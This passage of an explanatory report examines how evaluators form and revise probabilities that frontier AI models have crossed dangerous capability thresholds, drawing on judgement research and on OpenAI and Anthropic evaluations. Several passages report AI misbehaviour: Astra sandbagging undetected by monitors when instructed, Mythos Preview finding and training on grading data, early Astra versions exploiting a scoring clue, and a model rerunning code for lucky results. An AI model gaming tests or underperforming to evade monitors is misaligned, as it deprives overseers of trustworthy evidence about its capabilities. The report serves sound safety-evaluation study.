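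The casino players estimated a quantity, but evaluators give probabilities, and asking one person again may improve those even less. In *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) asked 64 people for the probability that statements comparing the populations of two American cities were true. Each person judged every statement twice. The score was the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for true and 0 for false), so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

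| Probability used | Average score |
|---|---|
| One answer by one person | 0.252 |
| Average of one person's two answers | 0.250 |
| Average of two people's answers | 0.234 |

Typical participants therefore scored slightly worse than someone who always said 50%, and averaging their own two answers only made them equal to that person. Averaging 32 people's answers lowered the score to 0.21 and almost eliminated the overconfidence. Each person gave both answers in the same session of about an hour, so people may have remembered some of their first answers, and a longer gap might have helped more.

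Averaging many people's judgements can also produce underconfidence, as Ariely and colleagues found when they reanalysed older data from 60 Swedish students. If several people reach 70% for different reasons, their reasons together may justify more than 70%. Evaluators who have all read the same test report have fewer different reasons to combine, so a developer shouldn't automatically raise their average.

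Repetition can help with yes-or-no verdicts as well. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* reports that combining each person's repeated decisions improved accuracy in matching unfamiliar faces. Threshold verdicts are also yes-or-no decisions, but an evaluator who misjudges what a test measures will probably give the same wrong verdict each time.

### Prompting a better second guess

If a second guess helps mainly because it draws on different knowledge, the right instructions might replace a three-week wait. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Their first guesses were typically wrong by about 130 years. Half the students then guessed again. The others had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was more likely too high or too low, and make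 a new guess on that basis.

Averaging the two guesses reduced the typical error by 0.3% for students who simply guessed again and by 4.1% for those with the special instructions. Averaging with another student's guess would have reduced it by 7.1%. The reduction was larger when the two guesses fell on opposite sides of the right date more often, which happened 8%, 14% and 18% of the time, respectively. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30%. If an evaluator answers 40% and then 50%, the average is 15 points off, no better than picking one of the answers at random. If the answers are 40% and 10%, the average is only 5 points off.

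White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed Herzog and Hertwig's data and found no advantage for the special instructions. Students who simply guessed again had repeated their first answer 20% of the time, against less than 1% for students given the instructions. Herzog and Hertwig had calculated the gain on every question and then taken each student's median. Because of the repeated answers, that median was exactly zero for more than half of the students who simply guessed again. When White and Antonakis instead compared each student's typical error before and after averaging, the error had fallen by 5.1 years in both groups.

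In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) argued that people's reluctance to change an answer is real and belongs in the comparison, but they accepted that the advantage depends on the measure of accuracy. The instructions may therefore help, but the evidence is too fragile for a developer to rely on them instead of asking more people.

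One step in those instructions, asking people whether their first guess was too high or too low, may do harm. In *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, Gaertig and Simmons (2021) ran nine studies with 8,465 people, who mostly estimated what percentage of others had some preference or habit. Half of them had to answer this question before guessing again. In the first five studies, the average of the two guesses was more accurate than the first guess 47% to 55% of the time without the question, and 46% to 50% of the time with it.

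People who answered the extra question were more likely to move their guess further from the middle of the scale, for example from 30% to 20%. Most first guesses were already too far from the middle, so moving them further made them worse. The extra question helped when the right answer was extreme. But nobody knows in advance whether the evidence on a new model supports an extreme probability, so an interviewer should avoid asking evaluators which way they were wrong. Asking only whether an answer was too high would be worse, since it also suggests the reply.

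### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers have designed several procedures for letting experts learn from each other without simply following the most senior or talkative person. The best known is the Delphi method, which the American research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. It has four steps:

1. The experts all read the same briefing, and each privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it.
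2. A facilitator removes the names and summarises the estimates, along with the main arguments for higher and lower values.
3. The experts read the summary and privately answer again.
4. The facilitator repeats the second and third steps until the answers settle, then usually averages them.

Three rounds typically take three to four months, which is about as long as evaluators have between new models. Two rounds by email over a week would be more realistic.

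The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) includes a conversation. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues describe it in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*. Experts first research the question alone and give an anonymous probability, with lower and upper bounds and their reasons. They then see everyone's estimates and discuss why these differ, including reasons the claim might be true and reasons it might be false. Finally, each expert gives a second anonymous probability, and the organiser combines these mathematically. Some versions give more weight to experts who did well on test questions.

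The discussion is mainly meant to make sure that the experts are all answering the same question, so they don't have to agree at the end. Hanea and colleagues use the second probabilities because they assume these are better than the first, as the experts have by then heard objections and gone over the evidence again. That assumption is sensible, but a developer can check it by keeping both sets of answers and comparing them with the correct answer whenever it becomes known.

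### Why agreement proves little

In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were usually more accurate than groups whose members answered once without feedback. Repeated rounds can help if the people who know least change their answers most.

Results were less encouraging in experiments where people mainly saw each other's answers, without reasons. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, 144 people answered factual questions five times. Between rounds, some people saw the average of the others' answers, some saw all of them, and a control group saw neither. The people in the first two groups moved closer together and became more confident, but their collective error didn't fall.

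Seeing other people's answers can make individuals more accurate but their group's average less accurate. Da and Huang (2015), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, found this on Estimize, a website where users forecast companies' earnings. Users who had looked at more of the public information gave less weight to their own knowledge. Their own forecasts improved, but the group's average got worse because it drew on less private knowledge. The researchers also worked with the website to control what users could see, and Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019) reports that forecasts made without seeing others' were clearly better collectively. That work covered 2,516 users and 730 companies.

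Frey and van de Rijt, in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, found much the same with majority votes. Groups whose members answered independently reached more correct majorities than groups whose members could be influenced by earlier answers in every session except one, which was a tie. In one session, the independent group got 24 of 25 questions right and the other group got 17. When people answer in turn, an early mistake can spread to later votes, which then look like independent support for it.

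A group can converge without learning anything. Suppose five evaluators put the probability that a model has crossed a threshold at 5%, 15%, 25%, 35% and 45%. They see the average, 25%, and each moves halfway towards it. Their new answers are 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 35%. The range has shrunk from 40 points to 20, but the average is still 25%, so any error in it is unchanged. Anyone who sees only the second set of answers will think the evaluators are much surer than they were at first.

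Suppose four evaluators say 10%, and the fifth says 90% after watching the model break into a well-defended system. The average is 26%. If all five move towards it, they will agree on a number that none of them had a good reason to hold. If the fifth evaluator instead explains what happened, the other four may raise their estimates to 80% or more. Because the group converges in both cases, a reader needs to know the evaluators' reasons to tell whether anyone learned something.

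### Expert panels on AI

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tried group judgement in a project on AI and the future of skills. Experts rated whether current AI could answer questions from the OECD's tests for adults and schoolchildren. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe the project's modified Delphi method, in which the experts completed a survey, discussed the results in a three-hour online meeting, and could then change their ratings.

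None of the experts revised their survey answers after the discussion, although many had explained during the meeting how they would change them. The survey was long, and they may have felt that they had already given their revised view. The project therefore had numerical answers from before the discussion, but only notes of what the experts thought afterwards. A developer could avoid this by collecting second answers before people leave the meeting.

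The project judged its method largely by whether the experts agreed. From the 2016 pilot to the later rounds, agreement rose on the literacy questions but not on the numeracy ones. Yet in discussion, the experts largely agreed about what AI could do with numeracy questions. Their ratings differed partly because some had imagined a system that only had to answer the given questions, while others had imagined one with the broader ability the questions were meant to test. Baret and colleagues conclude that the ratings never agreed well enough, despite several revisions of the instructions. The project began to rely more on benchmark results, which the experts had already been citing.

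*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes two studies from 2025 that used expert panels for a problem closer to capability thresholds, estimating how much AI would help cybercriminals. Malcolm Murray and colleagues asked security experts how likely an attacker would be to develop working malware with the help of a language model. The experts knew which hacking task was the hardest the model could solve, and that the attacker's chance without AI was 25%. There were two panels, and the experts answered in two rounds. The panels' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, with one panel consistently lower. At least one panel must therefore have been substantially wrong, however closely its own members agreed.

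Steve Barrett and colleagues then asked experts about ten quantities in a ransomware attack, such as the number of attackers and the size of the ransom. Their answers again moved closer together in the second round. No one could check either study against real attacks, because an estimate such as "the chance of success for this kind of attacker with this kind of model" has no outcome to compare it with. Breaking a risk into narrow questions can also make a panel look more united than it is. Experts may agree on every part and still disagree about the total if they doubt that the organisers combined the parts correctly.

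### Language models as the panel

Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with language models. They gave five copies of a model different roles, such as malware analyst or threat intelligence specialist, and used another copy as the facilitator. A panel like this takes far less time than a human one and can repeat the exercise with no record of its earlier answers.

The researchers checked the panels' accuracy on three cybersecurity benchmarks with published results. The panel received the scores of all but one AI system and estimated the missing score. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025, the estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average and correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. Guessing the average of the other systems would have been off by 12 to 20 points. The panels did much worse when the researchers withheld the names of the systems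 and benchmarks, so their estimates relied on real knowledge of the systems.

This is a better check than most human panels get, but it had only one round, so it doesn't test whether revising the answers helped. Predicting a benchmark score is also easier than judging what the score means for a threshold. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the missing system was better than every system the panel had seen, as is usually the case when a developer assesses its newest model.

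The researchers also compared the panels with human experts. On Murray's questions, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by 5 points on average, which is less than the two human panels differed from each other. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates differed by 12.8 points. Agreement with people is weaker evidence than agreement with known scores, since the people may be wrong.

Barrett's questions show what the rounds did to disagreement:

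| Average difference per question | First round | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Same model in different roles | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Different models in the same role | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Feedback almost eliminated the differences within each panel but barely affected those between the models. A developer that used only one model would see near-perfect agreement and not notice that another model gave a different answer. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the disagreement between models, instead of the final spread. The same advice probably applies to human evaluators from one company, who share tests, tools and colleagues.

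Language models may be most useful for testing a question before experts see it. On one of Barrett's questions, both model panels gave much lower ransom figures than the human experts. The briefing listed the share of victims who pay (30%) and the amount they pay ($550,000). Most of the model panellists multiplied the two, which gives an average of $165,000 per successful attack, but the question was about the amount paid by those who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. A developer could put its threshold question to several models, read their reasons and fix any ambiguity before asking its evaluators.

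### A procedure for re-asking

A developer that wants second answers on a threshold should plan for them before it collects the first ones:

1. Have each evaluator privately write down a probability and the main reasons for it, before any discussion.
2. Re-ask everyone, or a random sample chosen in advance, to avoid a one-sided follow-up like Anthropic's.
3. Leave as much time between the two answers as the schedule allows. If there is a discussion, share anonymous reasons as well as numbers.
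4. Repeat the original question word for word. Invite people to consider why the true probability might be higher and why it might be lower, without asking which way their first answer was wrong.
5. Use a neutral questioner who hasn't seen the first answers.
6. Keep both answers and ask for the reason behind every change.

The questioner could use wording like this:

> Please answer the same question again. You may keep or change your answer. Before you decide, think of one reason the probability might be higher than you first thought and one reason it might be lower. If you change your answer, what led you to change it?

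The reason for a change determines what the developer should do with the two answers:

| Reason for the change | What to do |
|---|---|
| Misread the question | Use the second answer, and check whether others misread it too |
| Remembered or learned a relevant fact | Check the fact, tell everyone, and ask them all again |
| Found a mistake in their own reasoning | Use the second answer |
| Moved closer to the others without a new argument | Use the first answer |
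| Can't give a reason | Average the two answers |

These rules follow from how the different kinds of error behave, and no one has tested them on threshold judgements. People also don't always know why they changed their minds, and few will admit to following the group. The developer should therefore report the average and the spread for both rounds, so readers can see how much the result depends on the rules.

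If time is short, one answer each from ten evaluators is usually more useful than two answers each from five. With the errors in the earlier table, ten people answering once have an expected squared error of 1.3, compared with 1.5 for five people answering twice. Re-asking is more useful when few people know the model well enough to judge it, or when the developer suspects that some evaluators misunderstood the question.

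## Revising the judgement after further tests

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of testing, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical cybersecurity level for Astra. On 1 September it concluded that the model had reached that level. Between those dates, its staff gathered more evidence, partly to find out whether an impressive test score was real.

The August announcement, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), cites test results and expert assessments but gives few details. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the evidence behind the final verdict. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then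 recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 39% on it and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.5%. The gap between the two models suggests that Astra wasn't relying only on memory. Astra's drop from 100% on ExploitBench doesn't measure how much it had memorised, because ExploitBench gives credit for partial success and the new test may not.

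OpenAI's own specialists also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but gave it no hints, and it broke into both. They then found that the browser version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it broke into that too.

Irregular, an outside security laboratory, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest real-world challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's threshold requires success against "many hardened" systems, so this result counts somewhat against the verdict. Test conditions may explain some of the disagreement, because Irregular ran the model without public internet access, while OpenAI's specialists let it search the web and direct up to 64 helper agents.

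The September verdict does little to confirm the August judgement, because "cannot rule out" fits a probability of 15% as well as one of 85%, and OpenAI did not publish a probability. The August statement would have looked just as reasonable if the company had decided in September that Astra fell short. The later verdict is also not an independent check, because the same company reached it under its own definition, and experts had contributed to both judgements. The sequence does show that a firm rule-out in August would have been a mistake by the standard OpenAI itself later applied.

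### How far one result should move an estimate

To revise a probability by the right amount, an evaluator needs to estimate how probable the test result is if the model has crossed the threshold, and how probable it is if the model has not. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

likelihood ratio = P(result | crossed) / P(result | not crossed)

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability of a crossing divided by the probability of no crossing, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25 (0.2/0.8).

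Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% probability that a model has crossed the threshold, then runs a hacking test. A model that has crossed it has a 40% chance of failing the test, perhaps because the test gives it too little time, while a model that has not crossed it has a 95% chance of failing. If the model fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. The odds fall from 0.25 to 0.105, which is a probability of about 9.5%.

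This negative result roughly halves the probability, whereas a positive result would have raised it to 75%. A model that has crossed the threshold has a 60% chance of passing the test and one that has not has a 5% chance, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 12. When a test misses many dangerous models but rarely flags a safe one, a positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one.

The 95% is fairly easy to estimate, because evaluators can run the test on older models that clearly fall short. The 40% is much harder to estimate, since hardly any models have crossed the threshold, and the revised probability depends heavily on it. The negative result lowers the probability only to 15.6% if a model over the threshold would fail 70% of the time, but to 2.6% if it would fail only 10% of the time. Evaluators should write down both estimates before they run the test, because afterwards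 they may be tempted to choose numbers that suit the result.

None of OpenAI's published evidence on Astra includes such estimates, but the same reasoning gives a rough ranking. Many models below the Critical level might score perfectly on a public test if they had seen the answers, so the perfect score should have changed the judgement only a little. The break-in to the official release of a hardened browser should have changed it a lot, because few such models would manage that without hints. Irregular's failures on hardened targets are harder to weigh, because nobody knows how often a Critical model would also have failed under Irregular's conditions.

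### Three tests with the same flaw

Two more negative results should be even more reassuring, but only if the tests go wrong for unrelated reasons, the same condition that applied to the duplicate passes in an earlier example. The table shows how many of 1,000 models, 200 of which have crossed the threshold, would still produce only negative results.

| Results so far | Crossed | Not crossed | Probability of a crossing |
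|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One negative | 80 | 760 | 9.5% |
| Two independent negatives | 32 | 722 | 4.2% |
| Three independent negatives | 13 | 686 | 1.8% |
| Three negatives with the same hidden flaw | 80 | 760 | 9.5% |

In the last row, all three tests use the same software around the model, and that software hides the ability of the same 80 models each time. An evaluator who treats the tests as independent will report 1.8% instead of 9.5%. With the 5% cut-off from the earlier example on the cost of safeguards, this evaluator would leave out safeguards that the evidence justifies.

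Three negatives look the same on paper in either case, so evaluators have to find out what the tests have in common.

### What the tests have in common

Weak capability elicitation is probably the most important shared error. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculations on AI chips. Experimental software around the model raised its best result from 190 times the original speed to 427 times. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about eight hours to achieve a 200-fold speed-up and about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up.

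Changing the software raised the same model's result from less than a day of expert work to more than a week. Anthropic ran 30 trials of each test, so the low result with the standard software didn't come from one unlucky attempt. More trials with that software would probably have made the company more confident in a figure that was less than half of what the model could do.

Comparing models under the standard software would also have been misleading. Anthropic later reported best results of 252 times for the older Claude Opus 4.5 and 399 times for Claude Mythos Preview. Under the standard software, Opus 4.6 looked weaker than Opus 4.5, the model it replaced, but its result with the experimental software was higher than both of these figures.

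The formal mark for this test was only 100 times, and Opus 4.6 beat that on average even with the standard software, so the discovery didn't change the official outcome. It would have if Anthropic had set the mark at 300.

A hidden setting can affect a whole set of tests at once. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that its evaluation software limited every model to 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) of working text, even models that could handle a million. It reran the Opus 4.6 tests without the limit and concluded that its earlier verdicts still stood. The company had also used Opus 4.6, under time pressure, to debug the software that was testing it. Anthropic judged the risk small because it had found no sign that the model had harmful goals, but a model with such goals could distort every test that used the software.

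Limited testing time can also hide ability. In OpenAI's browser test, Astra took 29 hours to break the weaker version and another 12 to break the official one. A test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure, and so would a second and third test with the same limit. Outside reviewers are especially likely to run short of time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week to test Opus 4.6 for biological risks. METR could later draw on months of public use, but only because it made its judgement after the release.

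A model that recognises when it is being tested could behave differently in every test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed to underperform in evaluations, could do so without its monitors noticing. Because Astra was following instructions, the finding isn't evidence that it underperforms by choice, but it does make a clean report from the monitors weaker evidence that a low score is genuine. This hardly matters for the cybersecurity verdict, which hidden ability would only strengthen, but it matters more where Astra scored low.

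Astra scored low on the tests for the Critical level in biology, which a model reaches if it could help an expert create a new biological threat. In four tests, versions of Astra had to predict the results of unpublished laboratory experiments, and they fell short of OpenAI's provisional mark in every one. For three of the tests, OpenAI also ran a version that it had trained not to refuse dangerous requests, so that refusals would not lower the scores.

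Those four negatives are reassuring, but less so than negatives from four unrelated tests would be. All four tests measure the prediction of laboratory results, so a model that was dangerous in some other way could fail them all. For three of them, OpenAI set the mark after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. If those experts expected too much of a dangerous model, all three marks are too high. OpenAI admits that the marks were difficult to set and expects to change them.

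Contaminated questions cause the opposite error, making a model look more capable than it is. More tests of the same kind don't help here either, because a model that has read about most published software flaws will do well on any test that uses them. OpenAI needed questions from after the training data ended, and it learned more from 20 new flaws than it would have from another few hundred old ones.

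Finally, a test may not measure what its name suggests. OpenAI retired a biology test after noticing that a label in the software revealed how many right answers each question had. Some early versions of Astra had found the clue. OpenAI retired another because it scored answers against the predictions of an older AI system, so a model could do well by copying that system's mistakes.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

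A test stops being useful when models on both sides of the threshold get the same result. Suppose that 98% of models over the threshold pass a test, but only 20% of models below it do. A failure then lowers the probability that a model is over the threshold from 20% to 0.6%. A few years later, models below the threshold have improved, and 97% of them pass as well. A pass now has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.97, and raises the probability from 20% to only 20.2%.

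The likelihood ratio has changed even though the test has not, because it depends on the models an evaluator might plausibly be looking at as much as on the questions, and those models are now different. An evaluator who keeps using the old ratio would raise the probability to 55% after every pass, and would soon raise false alarms about nearly every model.

Anthropic considered a score below 0.6 on one set of research tasks strong evidence that a model could not do an entry-level researcher's job. Three models scored above 0.6 (Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.604, Opus 4.6 at 0.612 and Mythos Preview at 0.65), but Anthropic judged that none of them had crossed its threshold for automated research.

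The company stopped reporting some of its tests because recent models all got similar scores. But dropping a test removes the evidence it provided. If a developer was 99% sure that its last model was below a threshold because that model failed a test, and the next model passes, the developer can't drop the test and remain 99% sure that the new model is below the threshold. It needs either new evidence or a higher estimate of the probability that the new model has reached the threshold.

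New tests may not stay useful for long either. OpenAI retired the two main tests it had used for the High cybersecurity level and adopted several harder ones. One of these was new for Astra and involved working out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts.

Tests can also be too hard to distinguish models over a threshold from models below it, in which case a failure is only weak evidence that a model is below. Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges in Irregular's set, although one was over the Critical threshold and the other below it if OpenAI's verdicts are right. Suppose that a model over the threshold fails such a test 90% of the time and a model below it fails 99% of the time. Three independent failures would then lower a 20% probability that a model is over the threshold to only about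 16%.

### Stopping when the result looks good

A developer that stops testing as soon as it likes the answer gets a biased verdict, even from good tests. The table compares three rules for the same 1,000 models, using the original hacking test, which models over the threshold fail 40% of the time. Repeated results are assumed to be independent.

| Rule for clearing a model | Crossed models cleared by mistake (of 200) | Other models flagged by mistake (of 800) |
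|---|---|---|
| Test once and clear it if the result is negative | 80 | 40 |
| Test up to three times and clear it at the first negative | 157 | 0 |
| Test three times and clear it only if all are negative | 13 | 114 |

A developer that follows the second rule will clear 78% of the models that have crossed the threshold. It gives extra tests only to worrying cases, so those tests can only change a worrying result into a reassuring one. The developer may sincerely believe that the extra tests make it thorough.

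Ignoring earlier results causes the miscalibration. If a model passes the test and then fails it, the correct probability is 56%, but an evaluator who ignores the pass will put it at 9.5%. An evaluator who counts every result can stop testing at any point and still be calibrated. Outside readers can only count every result if the developer publishes all the tests it ran, including those it later judged faulty.

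Developers probably look harder for mistakes in worrying results more often than they repeat a test until it gives the answer they want, which is rare. OpenAI made both of its checks on Astra because a result was worrying. It built the fresh test because a score looked too high, and it repeated the browser test because a success looked too easy. The checks were justified, and the worrying results held up. But if a company never checks its reassuring results as carefully, most of the mistakes that remain will make its models look less capable than they are.

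Anthropic's automated review of its research tests searches the records for broken tools and refusals, which lower scores, and for cheating, which raises them. The review found that Mythos Preview had discovered the data used to grade a forecasting task and had trained on it. Anthropic left those attempts out of the scores.

Changing the pass mark can have the same effect as stopping early. In one of Anthropic's biology trials, specialists write a plan for a difficult laboratory procedure with a model's help, and graders count how many of 18 possible critical mistakes it contains. Anthropic originally treated an average below 4.5 mistakes as an important warning. By February 2026 it had lowered this to 1.8, because it thought the lower figure better reflected how hard such plans are to carry out. Opus 4.6's group averaged 6.6 mistakes, so the change made no difference. Two months later, Mythos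 Preview's group averaged 4.3, which would have triggered the old warning but not the new one.

Anthropic announced the stricter mark well before it published that result, so it is unlikely to have chosen the mark to fit the result. Its reason for the change is also plausible. But readers who see only the new mark will think Mythos Preview fell far short, when the model had reached the level that once worried the company. Developers should report results against both marks for at least one round after a change.

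Some ways of selecting test results make verdicts more cautious. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several versions from different stages of training and based its assessment on the highest score any of them achieved. Like the third rule in the table, this misses fewer dangerous models but raises more false alarms.

### How early views shape later evidence

Multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same answer in any order. People's revisions often don't. In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the belief-adjustment model, in which people keep a running estimate and shift it as each piece of evidence arrives. How far they shift depends on where they already are. In its simplest form, with evidence of a strength between 0 and 1:

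after a worrying result: new = old + (1 − old) × strength

after a reassuring result: new = old − old × strength

Someone who starts at 20% and sees a worrying result of strength 0.5 moves to 60%. An equally strong reassuring result then brings them down to 30%. If the same two results arrive in the opposite order, the person falls to 10% and then rises to 55%. The last result counts for more because a result moves an estimate more when the estimate has further to go in that direction.

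The model predicts this recency effect when people revise their judgement step by step. When they take in a long series of simple items and judge only at the end, it predicts that the early items will count for more. Threshold assessments can involve both ways of judging, because the specialists who run the tests see results one at a time over several weeks, while company leaders may read a single report.

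Accounting researchers tested these ideas on auditors, who also collect evidence for weeks before giving a verdict. In 1990, Tubbs, Messier and Knechel found that auditors gave more weight to the latest evidence when the evidence was mixed, but that order made no difference when it was consistent. Evaluators should therefore worry most about order when results conflict, as in Astra's case, where outside and internal testers disagreed about hardened targets. They can reduce the effect by reviewing all the results together, in a different order, before settling on a probability.

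An early view can also influence which evidence people look for. In a 1984 experiment, Thomas Kida asked some auditors to consider whether a company would fail and others whether it would survive. The question had only a limited effect on which facts they thought relevant, and both groups paid more attention to signs of failure. Auditors can face lawsuits if they miss a failing company, which may explain their caution. Evaluators may not be as cautious, because they may never find out that they missed a model crossing a threshold.

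An evaluator who expects a model to fall short of a threshold could easily choose a very hard test and take the model's failure as confirmation. One who expects the model to cross the threshold could choose a test that every recent model passes. Both evaluators are acting honestly, but their tests could hardly have changed their minds. Before choosing a test, evaluators should work out how probable they would think it is that the model has crossed the threshold after each possible result. If the probabilities are nearly the same, they should run a different test.

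### Putting the shared error into the calculation

Real tests are rarely fully independent or exact copies of each other. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayesian networks to combine such evidence in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows from each quantity to those it influences. Each quantity has a table of probabilities, and software uses new evidence about one quantity to update the probabilities of the others.

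The arrows let an evaluator show what several tests have in common. In a small network for the hacking test, all three test results depend on whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the software around it hides its ability. If the software hides the ability, a model over the threshold fails every test. Otherwise, it fails each test independently one time in seven. As before, a model below the threshold fails each test 95% of the time, and the starting probability is 20%.

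| Chance that the software hides the ability | Probability after one negative | After three negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| 30% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| 50% | 13.1% | 12.8% |

With a 30% chance of a hidden software problem, a single test still misses 40% of the models over the threshold, as in the original example. But after three negative results, the probability that the model is over the threshold is now 8.1%, compared with 1.8% if the tests were independent. It stays higher because the extra tests rule out bad luck but not the software problem.

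The table also shows that the evaluator most needs to know the chance of a hidden problem. With a cut-off of 5%, three negative results are enough only if that chance is below about 18%. Jackson and colleagues recommend this sort of sensitivity analysis, in which researchers vary one input at a time to see which matters most. Their worked example is phishing, and no developer appears to have used their proposed network for a threshold verdict.

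They acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, that experts disagree, and that simple networks often treat each step as a success or a failure, which leaves out partial success. They also note that researchers have no set of known threshold crossings to check a network's outputs against. They suggest substitutes, such as checking whether a network would have predicted later cyberattacks from what people knew beforehand.

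Where data are missing, they suggest treating an expert's estimate like a small set of observations, and counting it as a larger set if the expert is more confident. This works if confident experts are right more often, but it could make matters worse if they resemble the overconfident officials in Friedman's survey, because the network would then give the most weight to the people who least deserve it. A developer could instead weight each expert by how well they have predicted earlier test results.

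Even without special software, a developer can ask its evaluators for the chance that all their tests share a serious flaw. The kernel result is a reason to answer higher than 1%. If they answer 30%, the developer would learn more in the next week from a second team than from a fourth test with the same software. The second team would build its own software around the model and work without having seen the first team's results.

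## Carrying a judgement over to the next model

Evaluators usually start from their verdict on the previous model and apply much the same methods to the new one. Anthropic publishes its verdicts with each major model, so readers can see how sure the company was each time. The first table lists some of its findings on automated research, starting in May 2025.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Verdict | Main evidence | How firmly Anthropic put it |
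|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Entry-level researcher | Next safety level ruled out | Automated research tasks | No doubt expressed |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Entry-level researcher | Not crossed | Staff survey | Could not cleanly rule it out |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Whole research staff, or doubled pace | Not crossed | Daily use, capability trend | Less sure than for any earlier model |
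| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Same | Not crossed | Daily use, capability trend | "Well short of" a doubling |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Same | Not crossed | Daily use, similarity to Mythos 5 | "Short of" a doubling |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Same | Risk still low | Comparison with staff, pace of progress | "Well below" its researchers |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Same | Not crossed, then met a day later | For the second verdict, expectations about future models | Two opposite verdicts |

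For biological weapons, Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new weapons that could cause far more damage than COVID-19. The second table covers the higher threshold.

| Date | Model | Verdict | Main evidence | How firmly Anthropic put it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Next safety level ruled out | Expert trials, automated tests | No doubt expressed |
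| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Not crossed | Expert ratings, trials | Risk low, "with substantial uncertainty" |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Not crossed, but near the border | Expert ratings, team exercises, automated tests | "Much less clear" than before |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Not crossed | Automated tests, comparison with Mythos 5 | No doubt expressed |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not crossed | Human and automated tests | "Some uncertainty" |

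None of the entries in the last columns is a probability, so readers can see that Anthropic's confidence changed but not by how much.

### Why confidence fell in April 2026

Automated tests were still useful for Opus 4. In one, the model has to speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic estimates that a person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Opus 4 achieved about threefold. Less than a year later, Mythos Preview achieved more than 40-fold, so its result could no longer be used as evidence that the model was below the capability threshold.

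Anthropic also had a new reason for concern. It had adapted an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines scores from hundreds of benchmarks into one number per model. Anthropic reasoned that AI couldn't be speeding up the development of capabilities unless they were rising faster than before. It found that they were rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on which model it took as the turning point.

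A faster rise in the index does not prove that AI caused it. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify, and concluded that the gains came from human research with little help from AI. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support publicly because the research was sensitive. It added that the index measures past progress, so any help that Mythos Preview gave to AI research would only show up in later models.

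The judgement about Mythos Preview rested mainly on daily use, in which the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones. In one session, it finished optimising some code and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning the same code to get a lucky measurement. However, outside testers found that it rediscovered four of the five key ideas in an unpublished machine-learning project, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two.

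Anthropic said the overall effect was to moderately decrease its confidence. Some decrease was clearly right, because it had lost its best rule-out tests and the measure it introduced alongside them had not ruled anything out.

### One jump or a faster pace

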